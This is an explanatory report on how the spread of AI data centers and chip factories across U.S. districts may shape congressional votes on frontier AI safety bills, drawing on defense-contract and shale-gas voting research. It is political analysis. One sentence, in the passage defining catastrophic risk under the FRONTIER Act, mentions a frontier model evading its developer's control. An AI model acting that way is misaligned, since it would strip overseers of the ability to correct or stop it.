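# How the regional distribution of AI investment shapes political support for safety regulation

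## Where AI investment goes and who can restrain frontier AI

AI companies, chipmakers and governments are building data centers, chip factories and research hubs in many parts of the United States. People who live near these sites stand to gain or lose from them, and they help elect the politicians who vote on laws about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies make. The spread of these sites could make such laws easier or harder to pass. This is more a political question than a technical one, and most of the evidence on it is American.

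### The sites and the districts

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power lines and cooling equipment that keep them running. Developers of frontier AI need data centers both to train a model, which can occupy many thousands of specialized chips for months, and to run the finished model for users. Users rarely know or care where a data center is, so a company can choose a location for its electricity, land or taxes. A chip factory etches circuits onto silicon wafers to make the chips. It costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. A research hub is a place where companies, universities or government laboratories gather the people who design and test AI systems. Siting means choosing where a facility goes and getting the approvals it needs there. The host region is the town, county, district or state that has the facility or expects to get it.

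Data centers, chip factories and AI research offices are concentrated in different places. Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centers in the world, and Texas ranks second to Virginia among the states. Arizona and Texas have drawn much of the new chip manufacturing, while most researchers at the leading American AI companies work in and around San Francisco. Richland Parish, a rural part of Louisiana where Meta is building one of its largest data centers, has a large economic stake in AI construction but almost none in AI research.

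In the June 2026 Politico article *What Most Battleground House Districts Have In Common*, Allen and Baustin (2026) used records from the industry tracker Data Center Map and found about 1,500 data centers planned or under construction in 232 of the 435 House districts. The split between the parties was nearly even. Of the 69 districts with a competitive race in 2026, most of them held by Republicans, 40 had at least one project.

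A majority of the full House is 218, so the districts with a project outnumber the votes that a bill needs. Their members could block or pass any bill in the House if they all voted together, but the map alone doesn't show whether they would defend the industry or oppose it. Developers don't seem to seek out or avoid swing seats, since about 58 percent of competitive districts have a project, compared with 52 percent of the rest. The count is also rough, because it gives a modest server hall the same weight as a campus that draws as much power as a city, includes some planned projects that will never open, and leaves out data centers already in operation.

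### Why places matter to members of Congress

A member of the House represents one district of roughly 760,000 people and faces its voters every two years, while a senator represents one state. Nobody in Congress answers to the country as a whole, so a benefit or burden concentrated in one place carries more political weight than the same amount spread across the nation. The builders, landowners, school boards and neighbors of a data center know what they have gained or lost and which politicians helped, and they can organize. They are a local constituency, meaning people in a host region who share a stake in a facility and can reward or punish politicians over it. Political scientists use the term distributive politics for the study of how benefits to particular places affect votes and laws.

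A family living next to a data center that runs a frontier model is in no more danger from it than a family a thousand miles away. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone develop a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. A member of Congress who votes for safety rules therefore gives constituents only a small share of a protection that everyone receives. If those constituents believe that the rules threaten a local project, the member is asking them to risk a benefit that only they would receive.

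### Three kinds of law

Safety regulation, data center rules and preemption do different things, and different bodies pass them. Much confusion in this debate comes from treating any law with "AI" or "data center" in its title as a law against the industry.

Safety regulation restrains how companies develop or release frontier AI. It includes required testing, outside audits, power to block a release, and limits on computing power. Congress can pass it for the whole country, and states can pass their own unless Congress forbids them. Counties and towns play almost no part. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines these laws, which center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

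The executive branch has some power to restrain frontier AI without a new statute. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Two months later Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI safety laws, wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" and argued for a statute instead (ARI, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Congress did not have to vote on any of this, so local constituencies had no vote to reward or punish. However, a president can drop such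 controls as easily as he adopted them.

Data center rules cover zoning, electricity charges, water and tax breaks. Counties, cities and towns decide most questions of land use, under powers that their states give them. State legislatures write state tax breaks, and state utility commissions set most retail electricity charges. Congress has a limited role, for example over federal land or interstate power lines, but siting is mainly a local and state matter. A construction moratorium, which temporarily halts the building of data centers, is also a data center rule. If a county stopped all new data centers for a year, a company could still release a dangerous model that it had trained somewhere else, and a federal audit of that model would not change the county's zoning. Data center rules can affect AI models indirectly, since a company that cannot find sites will have less computing power,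 but voting for limits on data centers is different from voting to regulate models.

Only Congress can preempt state AI laws, which means barring states from making or enforcing them. A preemption bill can include a strict federal safety standard, a weak one, or none, as in the failed 2025 attempt to freeze state AI laws. It can also leave data center rules alone. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 would bar states from regulating AI development, which the administration considers "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but let them keep their zoning authority over AI infrastructure. A Republican whose district strongly opposes a data center could vote for that framework without giving up any local control of the building, while a strong supporter of safety regulation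 could vote against it. A member's vote on preemption is therefore poor evidence of their views on safety or data centers, unless one knows what else was in the bill.

### Federal safety bills in 2026

Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI safety. By December 2026 it had several proposals before it. Over six months, the proposals changed most in how they would treat state law.

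The House effort began in June with a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Four other members, two from each party, joined them. Roll Call reported that the draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Those companies would have to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risk and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. They would also have to hire independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with a federal license to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would issue the licenses, and its authorized budget would rise to $100 million a year from a current appropriation of $15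 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though states could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. Roll Call noted, however, that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the two sponsors argued for a single standard on the grounds that the risks of AI do not stop at state lines. Because those risks are so diffuse, safety regulation is also hard to sell district by district.

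Safety groups liked the duties but strongly opposed accepting preemption in exchange for them. Brad Carson, a former Oklahoma congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the states' minimum standards into a maximum while the technology was still changing quickly. His group had already begun running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, opposing preemption. The advertisements appealed to Trahan's own voters about AI law rather than data centers.

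On July 23, the same six members introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record on a bill-tracking service, listed no further action by early September. One of the six, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, represents Loudoun County, the core of the northern Virginia data center cluster. One sponsor is not much evidence, but his support for the bill shows that hosting data centers does not always turn a member against safety regulation.

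The July bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train (that is, a hundred trillion trillion), and its duties grow with the size of the company. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or when deploying it, and would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
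- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo an independent audit every year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, would in addition hire a licensed verification organization to assess its precautions continuously.

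Under the bill, the verifier would accept a model's precautions if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing and then go to court, and defying an order could cost it up to $10 million per violation per day. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and would replace the informal power that the administration had been using.

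All of these duties fall on companies that develop or verify models. A county that hosts a data center would have nothing to file or enforce.

The July bill would also restrict states less than the June draft. It would stop them from placing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could keep laws that protect minors, govern the use of AI or apply generally. The aim was still "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, but some critics of the June draft softened their opposition. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions but asked for more changes.

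Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a September Reuters report that outlined the bill, based on two Senate aides, a person familiar with the talks and a lobbyist. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not published a text or settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests.

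A coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies responded quickly to the override, writing on September 16 to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, the coalition asked for mandatory standards set by government, independent audits, and minimum federal rules that states could add to.

By late November the House had moved much closer to that position. On November 19 Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Their plan combines safety frameworks and incident reporting with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy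 said it would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Targeted News Service reported that the three released a full discussion draft on December 2. It also reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow.

In the Senate, Adam Schiff of California proposed the MONITOR Act, which goes furthest of the three bills and would require developers to get a government license before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Hashim and colleagues compared the bills on December 4 and found that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations, and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Only six months earlier,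 Obernolte and Trahan had proposed preempting state laws on AI development for three years.

None of this is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then will lapse. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats are set to hold both chambers, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Many of the members who consider the new versions will have data centers under construction in their home states or districts.

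### The question and three answers

There are three views on how spreading AI investment across more of the country affects safety regulation. The first is that it makes regulation harder to pass, because every new site creates workers, landowners and officials who depend on the industry and will press their representatives to protect it. The second is that it makes regulation easier to pass, because every new site also brings higher electricity bills, lost farmland and resentment of technology companies, and politicians can turn that anger into votes for restraint. The third is that the location of investment matters little, because members of Congress follow their party, their president and national opinion even when the money is spent in their own districts.

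## Why spread investment may create defenders, and the record of defense contracts

AI sites may create defenders of the industry because a safety law that benefits the country as a whole can still cost a district with a site more than it gains. Suppose a law is worth $10 to every American, or about $3.4 billion in all, but leads a company to drop a project worth $100 million to one House district. The district's 760,000 people would gain $7.6 million from the law and lose the $100 million.

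Winners and losers from a law also differ in how likely they are to act politically. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a law would bring millions of people $10 each, each of them will get the money whether or not she helps to pass it, so she has little reason to write a letter or join a group. An electrician who expects three years of work from a project, or a farmer with 200 acres to sell, has far more at stake, and there are few enough such people to organize. Their representative hears from them often and rarely from the winners. Safety regulation is an extreme case because voters can't see the accidents it prevents, though they can see a data center that a company abandoned half-built.

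But anger in one district affects only one of the 435 votes in the House. Members whose constituents lose nothing don't have the same reason to oppose the law. Spreading the investment across more districts is supposed to give more members that reason.

### Claiming credit at home

Members of Congress try to avoid blame for local losses, but they also seek local gains they can take credit for. The political scientist David Mayhew made the classic version of this argument in 1974, and Evans (2011) summarizes it in *Pork Barrel Politics*, a review of research on local projects. A member can believably claim to have won a project for the district, but very few can claim to have produced a broad national law, so on such laws most take a position that pleases voters and leave the work to more powerful colleagues. The cost of a local project is spread across taxpayers everywhere, so few notice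 their share.

Congressional appropriators recommended nearly $15 billion for fiscal 2025 that the Pentagon had not requested, spread over several hundred research and procurement programs, according to Roll Call's *Hill wants $15 billion for weapons Pentagon didn't seek* (2025). Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who had a part in these additions, promised to keep helping defense companies "that support jobs in my district".

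Some projects are too small to have this effect. Kasdin and Lin (2019), in *Contracts, Agency Vulnerability, and the Allocation of Federal Funds*, argue that legislators can claim credit only for contracts or grants large enough for people to notice. A legislator can claim credit at the opening of a billion-dollar data center, but probably not for a parts order that gives twelve machinists work.

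Mayhew's argument implies that members have a reason to want AI projects, but that they have a reason to vote against a popular safety law only if it would hurt some of their constituents. Where the law puts no local project at risk, supporting it is an easy way to please voters, and Mayhew expected members to take such positions.

### Why coalitions grow beyond a majority

Researchers who studied Congress repeatedly found that nearly every member got a share of local projects. Early theories had predicted that a bare majority of 218 House members would keep the projects for themselves and make the other 217 pay. Barry Weingast offered an explanation in *A rational choice perspective on congressional norms* (1979). Members don't know in advance whether they will be in the winning coalition, so they do better under a rule that includes everybody.

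Suppose each project is worth $10 million to its district and costs $8 million, with all 435 districts sharing the cost equally. If 218 members pass projects for their own districts alone, every district pays about $4 million. The 218 districts with projects each gain about $6 million, and the other 217 each lose about $4 million. A member with an even chance of being in either group can expect a gain of about $1 million for the district. If all 435 districts get a project, each pays $8 million and receives $10 million, for a certain gain of $2 million, about twice the expected gain when only 218 districts get projects.

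This calculation holds only if a project is worth more than it costs. Kenneth Shepsle and Weingast explained why members might include wasteful projects anyway. As Evans describes their reasoning, the money a project spends in the district counts politically as a benefit. An economist would count a construction crew's wages as a cost, but the local member would claim credit for them.

This part of the theory carries over to AI less easily. Oversized coalitions form to hand out spending, so they may well explain broad support for chip factory subsidies or federal research hubs. A safety law distributes no comparable spending, and members from places without AI investment have no share to protect. Evans describes how coalition leaders also offer local projects to win votes for a law of general interest. Sponsors of a safety bill could do the same by placing a model-testing center or a university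 research program in the districts of undecided members.

### How far spread helps an industry

Spreading jobs across more districts might help an industry only up to a point. As a second illustration, suppose a limit on frontier AI threatens 66,000 jobs, divided equally among the districts that have any, and a member opposes the limit if at least 300 of those jobs are in their district.

| Districts sharing the jobs | Jobs in each | Members who oppose the limit |
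|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,300 | 20 |
| 220 | 300 | 220 |
| 435 | about 152 | 0 |

If the industry's jobs are in 20 districts, it has 20 defenders in the House and loses easily. If they are spread across 220, it has a majority. If the same jobs are spread across every district, no member has enough jobs at stake to object, and the industry has no defenders. The best number of districts for the industry is its total number of jobs divided by the number that must be threatened before a member objects, which here gives 220. If that threshold were 1,000 jobs, the industry could have at most 66 defenders.

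Real members have no fixed threshold, and nobody knows what a typical one would be. Real jobs are also spread unevenly. If half of the 66,000 jobs were in 20 districts and the other half were scattered over the remaining 415, those 415 would have about 80 each, and the industry would again have only 20 defenders despite having jobs in every district. A count of states or districts with AI investment therefore exaggerates the industry's support unless it also shows how much each place has.

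But an industry often needs fewer than 218 members to stop a bill. A committee chair can decline to schedule it, and in the Senate 41 of 100 members can block most legislation. A member with 3,300 jobs at stake will also work much harder to protect them than one with 300, and can trade votes on other subjects for help on this one. A few deeply affected districts may be more useful to an industry than they appear in the table.

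### Political engineering and the F-35

Franklin Spinney, a longtime Pentagon analyst, popularized the term "political engineering" for placing defense contracts in many congressional districts so that Congress will find a weapons program hard to cut or cancel. In *Defense Power Games*, he paired it with "front loading", which means understating the full cost of a weapon to get the program started. By the time the true cost comes out, many members have jobs in their districts to protect. POGO, a group that investigates government waste, covered a new bomber in *Business as Usual*, where Spinney says that officials spread subcontracts to "deliberately magnify the power of these forces to punish Congress" if it later tries to end a program.

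In *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States*, Opalo quotes the journalist James Fallows on how contractors reason. A $10 million contract in one district wins one representative, two $5 million contracts in two districts are twice as good, and three $3 million contracts are better still. If contractors kept dividing the work, they would reach the limit in the table above, because at some point the contracts become too small for anyone to defend.

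The F-35 fighter is the usual example. Lockheed Martin, which builds it, says on its *Economic Impact* web page that the program supports more than 290,000 American jobs in 49 states and Puerto Rico and adds about $72 billion a year to the economy. The same page lists 1,900 suppliers in one place and 1,650 in another. The $72 billion comes from a paper that the consultancy AeroDynamic Advisory wrote and Lockheed published. It includes $34 billion in direct activity and $38 billion that the consultants estimated with a multiplier.

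State politicians use these figures in their own lobbying. One of the *FY27 F-35 Governor Support Letters*, to the head of the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, states that 391 Ohio companies support the program, with 15,300 direct and indirect jobs and $2.9 billion a year in economic impact. An opinion piece in the Star-Telegram, a newspaper in Fort Worth, where Lockheed assembles the plane, credits the program with more than 49,000 jobs and $9.9 billion a year in Texas.

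So Texas alone has about a sixth of the jobs. On one recent order for 198 aircraft, the Fort Worth plant is to do 59 percent of the work, according to Mexico Business News' *Lockheed Martin Secures US$1 Billion Pentagon Deal for 198 F-35s*. A map that Opalo reproduces shows parts coming from more than 90 congressional districts, only about a fifth of the House, so the figure of forty-nine states makes the work sound more widely spread than it is.

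The program is so large that this may not matter much. Divided equally, 290,000 jobs would come to about 670 per district, more than twice the threshold in the example. Few industries could cover the whole country and still provide a noticeable number of jobs in each district. But the count includes indirect jobs, and many people who hold them may not know that their work depends on a fighter plane.

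Spreading production across many states has not always saved a weapon. Lockheed's program manager for the F-22, an earlier fighter, said that continuing to build it would preserve 90,000 to 95,000 jobs, with parts from 44 states, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Jobs, Jobs, Jobs*. In July 2009 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove funding for more planes, and production ended. President Obama had threatened a veto, and his defense secretary, Robert Gates, had argued that the military had enough F-22s. Gates also wanted to buy F-35s faster, so Lockheed and some of its suppliers had other work coming. The case shows that a determined president with a military argument can defeat a program that supports jobs in most states, at least when the companies losing work have other work coming.

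### Whether contracts follow political power

If political engineering works as Spinney describes, contracts should go where they win the most support. The evidence for this is mixed, and it is weakest for the largest example, the supply contracts of World War II, which were worth more than $3 trillion in today's money. In *The Arsenal of Democracy*, Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf (2017) found that the factories a state had in 1939 strongly predicted how much of this spending it received, and that winning the 1944 presidential election was a secondary consideration at best. A country fighting for survival may behave differently from one at peace, but Kenneth Mayer, in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), also found little evidence that the peacetime Pentagon steered its contracts to win votes in Congress.

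Studies of individual members find more evidence of political influence. Barry Rundquist and Thomas Carsey, in *Congress and Defense Spending* (2002), found that states with members on the defense committees tended to do better in military procurement. *Dead Money* (Venkatraman 2022), an undergraduate thesis, looked at House seats left empty when a member died or resigned mid-term, because the district loses its representative for some months but otherwise stays the same. Between 2001 and 2021, districts received 6.68 percent less federal contract money in quarters when their seat was empty. In districts with a lot of contracting, the drop was 15.39 percent. These figures cover all federal contracts, not just defense, and they suggest that a member's effort brings in some money, though districts receive most of it without that effort.

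Members also protect local firms from rules that Congress has already passed. *Who Gets Protection from Protectionism?*, by Cho, Lee and You, examines President Trump's 2017 order that agencies enforce the Buy American Act more strictly. The act tells agencies to prefer American-made goods but gives them wide discretion over waivers. The study follows 2,053 firms from 2015 to 2019 using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in one group with the change in a similar group. Firms that had relied on Chinese suppliers lost federal contracts compared with similar firms that bought only from American ones. Firms whose House member sat on an important committee, such as Appropriations, or was born locally largely avoided these losses and kept their Chinese suppliers.

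This matters for frontier AI because the safety bills in Congress would leave many decisions to officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to suspend a dangerous model. A member who voted for the bill could later phone the department on behalf of a local company, and roll-call votes, which record each member's choice, would not show it. However, Cho and colleagues located firms by their headquarters and main contracting sites, so their findings apply more to members who represent an AI developer's offices than to those who represent its data centers.

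Presidents also influence where federal money goes. Bloomberg Law's *Canceled Federal Contract Work Falls Mostly on Blue Districts* (October 2025) counted $21.1 billion in contract work that the Trump administration had cut. Of this, $17.5 billion was in Democratic districts, although the two parties had almost the same number of affected districts. These cuts show that a local stake in federal money can make a district vulnerable to the president as well as protective of the program. The totals alone don't prove that the administration targeted its opponents, since many contractors work in and around cities that elect Democrats.

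Big defense contracts are also less widely spread than the talk of 49 states suggests. Drexel University (2024) looked at Pentagon contracts worth more than $500 million between 2021 and 2024 and found 192 awards, totaling $340 billion, in just 41 metropolitan areas. Most other places get their share through subcontracts or research. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Spending and Your District* notes that many districts have universities or research centers that receive money to develop weapons.

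### Whether contracts change votes

Ray (1981), in *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives*, describes Robert Leggett, a California Democrat who was among the keenest members of the Armed Services Committee to cut military spending but lobbied hard for the naval shipyard and air force base in his district. Leggett said that if 8,000 people there were working on a submarine, he was "not about to terminate the contract". Ray asked whether such jobs would also make a member vote for higher military spending in general. Earlier studies had found only small correlations between the two, and some suggested that party and ideology counted for more.

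Similarly, a member may fight to keep a data center that is under construction at home, as Leggett fought for his submarine, and still vote to audit the models that run inside it. The claim that AI sites create opponents of safety regulation holds only if a local stake changes how a member votes on the whole subject, which is the broader effect Ray was looking for.

Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, found some evidence of such an effect. He studied the first defense budget of the Reagan buildup, for fiscal 1982, and used three House votes to estimate how much each of 108 representatives wanted to spend. The average was $195.5 billion. Other things being equal, representatives from states that received $1,000 more per person in Pentagon money preferred budgets about $7.7 billion larger, or roughly 4 percent of the average. The estimate is uncertain,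 with a plausible range from under $1 billion to almost $15 billion. A gap of $1,000 per person was also very large at the time, since the entire appropriation came to less than $900 per American.

Public opinion had a larger effect. Bartels measured it with a survey that used a seven-point scale, from greatly decreasing defense spending to greatly increasing it. Representatives whose districts averaged one point higher preferred a defense budget almost $13 billion larger. He estimated that public demand for more defense added almost $17 billion to the final budget. Nearly all of that came from members who responded to opinion whether or not their seats were safe. Local defense spending probably shaped some of that opinion, so the $7.7 billion estimate may miss part of the spending's influence. Still, if voters nationwide want AI regulation as strongly as they wanted a military buildup in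 1980, Bartels's results suggest that a local stake of ordinary size would do little to prevent it.

In *The Phantom Menace*, Jarvis (2001) found little evidence that local contracts influenced congressional votes on missile defense in the 1990s, even though the money went to a few companies at a few sites, which should have made local influence easier to detect. He scored members from 0 to 1 on how often they voted for missile defense. Being a Republican added 0.50 to a House member's score, even after he accounted for ideology. Having a major missile defense contractor in or near the district added 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The results for senators were much the same. James Lindsay similarly found in a 1990 study of votes on strategic nuclear weapons that members' general policy views predicted their votes far better than local contracts did.

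Jarvis had limited ability to detect an effect of contracts. Republicans supported missile defense almost unanimously, which left little for a contract to change, and few members had a contractor nearby. He did find one sign of industry influence in cosponsorship, a less visible activity. House members who received the most campaign money from defense companies were considerably more likely to cosponsor bills supporting missile defense than those who received none, though all the factors he tested explained only about 4 percent of the variation. A company can give to any member, wherever its plants are, so if contributions matter more than contracts, an AI company has less need to spread its buildings across districts.

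*Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* (2008), a study of Senate votes from 1947 to 2000, challenges the view, held by most researchers at the time, that ideology was the main influence on congressional votes about defense and that constituents' economic interests were not very important. One of its objections is that earlier researchers looked only at who was paid to supply the military and ignored the wider economic stakes that regions had in foreign policy. It would be easy to make a similar mistake with AI by looking only at data centers. A district without one may have hospitals, banks or software firms that want the newest models as soon as possible.

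The political scientist Rebecca Thorpe makes the best case for the influence of local money. In *The American Warfare State*, she accepts that most statistical studies find no systematic effect of contracts on support for military spending, but argues that they find none because they treat a defense plant as equally important wherever it stands. A plant in greater Los Angeles is one employer among thousands, while a thinly populated district's economy may depend on the same plant. When she accounts for how much a district relies on the military industry, she finds that "a critical subset" of members of Congress have a strong interest in continued spending.

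Thorpe's list of economically reliant districts for 2005 and 2006 includes all of Alaska, with 13 defense facilities and about two people per square mile, as well as Wyoming, South Dakota and parts of Mississippi and Alabama. Most members from the listed districts were Republicans, but several were Democrats. One of them, Raúl Grijalva of Arizona, later helped lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which regularly proposed cutting the military budget, so a district's economic reliance doesn't determine its member's views.

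Many districts are at the other extreme, with few or no defense contracts. In Thorpe's data, the average value of prime contracts was $151 million, but the median was zero, and the median number of subcontracts was one. A researcher who looks for the effect of contracts across all 435 districts is therefore studying mostly districts with too little contract work to defend.

Party still accounts for the largest difference in Thorpe's numbers. On a scale of support for defense spending from 0 to 1, Republicans average 0.88 and Democrats 0.41. But defense contracts may have shaped the parties' positions too. Thorpe (2016), in *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, notes that Democrats in Congress supported military spending more than Republicans did in the 1950s. Over the following decades, contracts went disproportionately to the South and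 West and to places outside the cities, while the South became Republican. By the 1980s the parties had switched positions. If she is right, a study that compares members of the same party will miss part of the effect, because local spending helped shape the party's position. However, the Vietnam War and the realignment over civil rights happened in the same years, and it is hard to say how much of the switch would have occurred without the shift in contracts.

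These studies offer modest support for the idea that spread investment creates defenders. A member will usually fight for a specific local project. A large stake in a small economy may also affect the member's votes on broader policy, and over decades it may even shift a party. An ordinary contract in an ordinary district does not seem to change how a member votes on national policy. For AI, this suggests looking less at the number of host districts and more at the few rural ones where a single campus dominates the tax base.

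### AI companies and local support

Most of the argument that AI sites will turn members of Congress against safety regulation is extrapolated from defense contracts. The AI industry does campaign for local support, but so far mostly to defend the data centers themselves. In December 2025, *Data centers have a political problem* (Miller, 2025) reported that technology companies and lobbyists were spending millions of dollars to promote data centers as sources of jobs and growth, after candidates had won elections by opposing them. A new AI trade group was giving members of Congress talking points and organizing visits to data centers. Another group, the Data Center Coalition, had nearly tripled its lobbying spending from one quarter to the next.

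Political engineering is supposed to prevent this kind of trouble. A weapons contractor can choose its suppliers from the start to win legislators' votes, and each supplier gets steady work. AI developers choose sites for their power and land, and then have to persuade nearby residents to accept them.

Some politicians already welcome AI investment. Goldman (2025), in *Huge AI data centers are turning local elections into fights*, describes Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, sharing the stage at an AI summit with the state's Republican senator, Dave McCormick. President Trump also attended. Amazon had just announced $20 billion of data center campuses in two Pennsylvania counties. Joanna Doven, who created a group called the AI Strike Team to bring the industry to Pittsburgh, complained of jobs going to Ohio and asked, "Where are our data centers?" Consistent with Mayhew's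 account, officials from both parties want credit for a local project enough to appear beside their opponents.

They would not necessarily go on to oppose safety regulation. The 232 House districts where Politico found a data center planned or under construction come close to the ideal spread in the example above. But Goldman reports that Meta expects only 300 to 500 permanent jobs at its $10 billion site in Louisiana. Most data centers are far smaller. The jobs would also have to be at risk from regulation. When Congress cancels a submarine, the shipyard loses the work because the government is the customer. Private companies pay for most data centers, and an audit of a model does not directly take anything from a town that hosts a data center, though a strict limit on computing power might.

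A small test of the difference came in October 2025, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made data centers report their water use, only weeks after he signed the state's frontier AI safety law. Megan Mullin, a professor of public policy at UCLA, told Goldman that the veto might help Newsom win endorsements and funding from the technology industry for his next campaign.

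## Coal, oil and gas regions and votes on climate rules

A limit on carbon emissions benefits people everywhere, but it directly threatens the regions that produce coal, oil and gas because it reduces demand for the fuels that fund their wages, royalties and taxes. An audit of an AI model poses no such direct threat to the regions that host the AI industry. If a local economic stake can turn members of Congress against a rule that helps the whole country, the effect should appear in their votes on climate rules.

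### Shale gas and House votes

Most coal and oil regions have had their industry for generations, so it is hard to separate its influence from the rest of their politics. Shale gas made this easier because new drilling methods suddenly made the gas under some places valuable. Shale holds gas too tightly for ordinary wells, but in the early 2000s companies learned to drill sideways through the rock and crack it with water and chemicals, a process known as fracking. In the Haynesville Shale of Louisiana and Texas, companies at one point offered landowners $10,000 to $30,000 an acre up front, plus a quarter of the value of the gas.

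In *The Broad Impact of a Narrow Conflict*, Cooper, Kim and Urpelainen (2018) compared House districts just inside the edge of the Marcellus Shale, which lies under Pennsylvania and nearby states, with neighboring districts just outside it. They assumed that which side of the edge a district fell on was nearly random. They measured voting with the League of Conservation Voters' list of major environmental votes, which identifies the pro-environment side of each one. Using difference-in-differences, they compared how voting in the two groups changed between 2003–2004, when almost nobody outside Texas was thinking about shale, and 2010–2011, when the boom was under way.

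In the simplest version of the comparison, members from shale districts took the pro-environment side 43 percent of the time before the boom and 33 percent after it. Members from neighboring districts went from 38 percent to 43 percent. Pro-environment voting in the shale districts therefore fell by about 15 percentage points relative to their neighbors, and estimates from other versions are as high as 20.

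Most of this shift came from new members. Shale districts became 26 to 35 points more likely than their neighbors to have a Republican representative. In districts that the same party held throughout, the shift in voting was at most about 8 points, and the evidence for it was weak. Voters who chose a Republican because of gas also got that member's votes on subjects unrelated to drilling, such as oceans and wildlife. Those votes also seem to have shifted, although the estimates are imprecise.

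The study covers only 55 districts and one election after the boom, the Republican landslide of 2010. Comparing neighboring districts removes the part of the landslide that affected both groups equally. However, the House had passed a climate bill in 2009, which gave voters in coal districts a separate reason to vote against Democrats. Coal and shale overlap in places such as West Virginia, so some of the change that the study attributes to gas may have come from coal.

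A study with a wider range of places and years reached similar conclusions. Fedaseyeu, Gilje and Strahan (2016), in *Voter Preferences and Political Change*, followed seven states from 1996 to 2012 and measured the boom by the number of wells. Wells create a problem that rock does not, since companies might prefer to drill where Republicans already dominate and welcome them. The authors checked for this in several ways:

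- Before the boom, shale areas were not consistently more Republican than other areas, and they were not already moving toward the Republicans.
- The results were similar when they left out every place that never had a boom, though weaker for governors' races.
- The results were also broadly similar when they predicted drilling from maps of the shale, which local politicians could not influence.
- In exit polls, people who called themselves Democrats were more likely to vote Republican in districts with more drilling, so newcomers alone did not cause the change.

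When a district went from no drilling to the average level after a boom, the Republican share of the House vote rose by about 3 percentage points, and by 4.5 points where a Democrat held the seat. Democrats' chance of losing such a seat rose by almost 23 points. The seat losses are harder to interpret than the vote shares, because Texas redrew its districts in 2003, just as the boom began. But Republican candidates for the Senate, who run statewide, also gained in counties with drilling.

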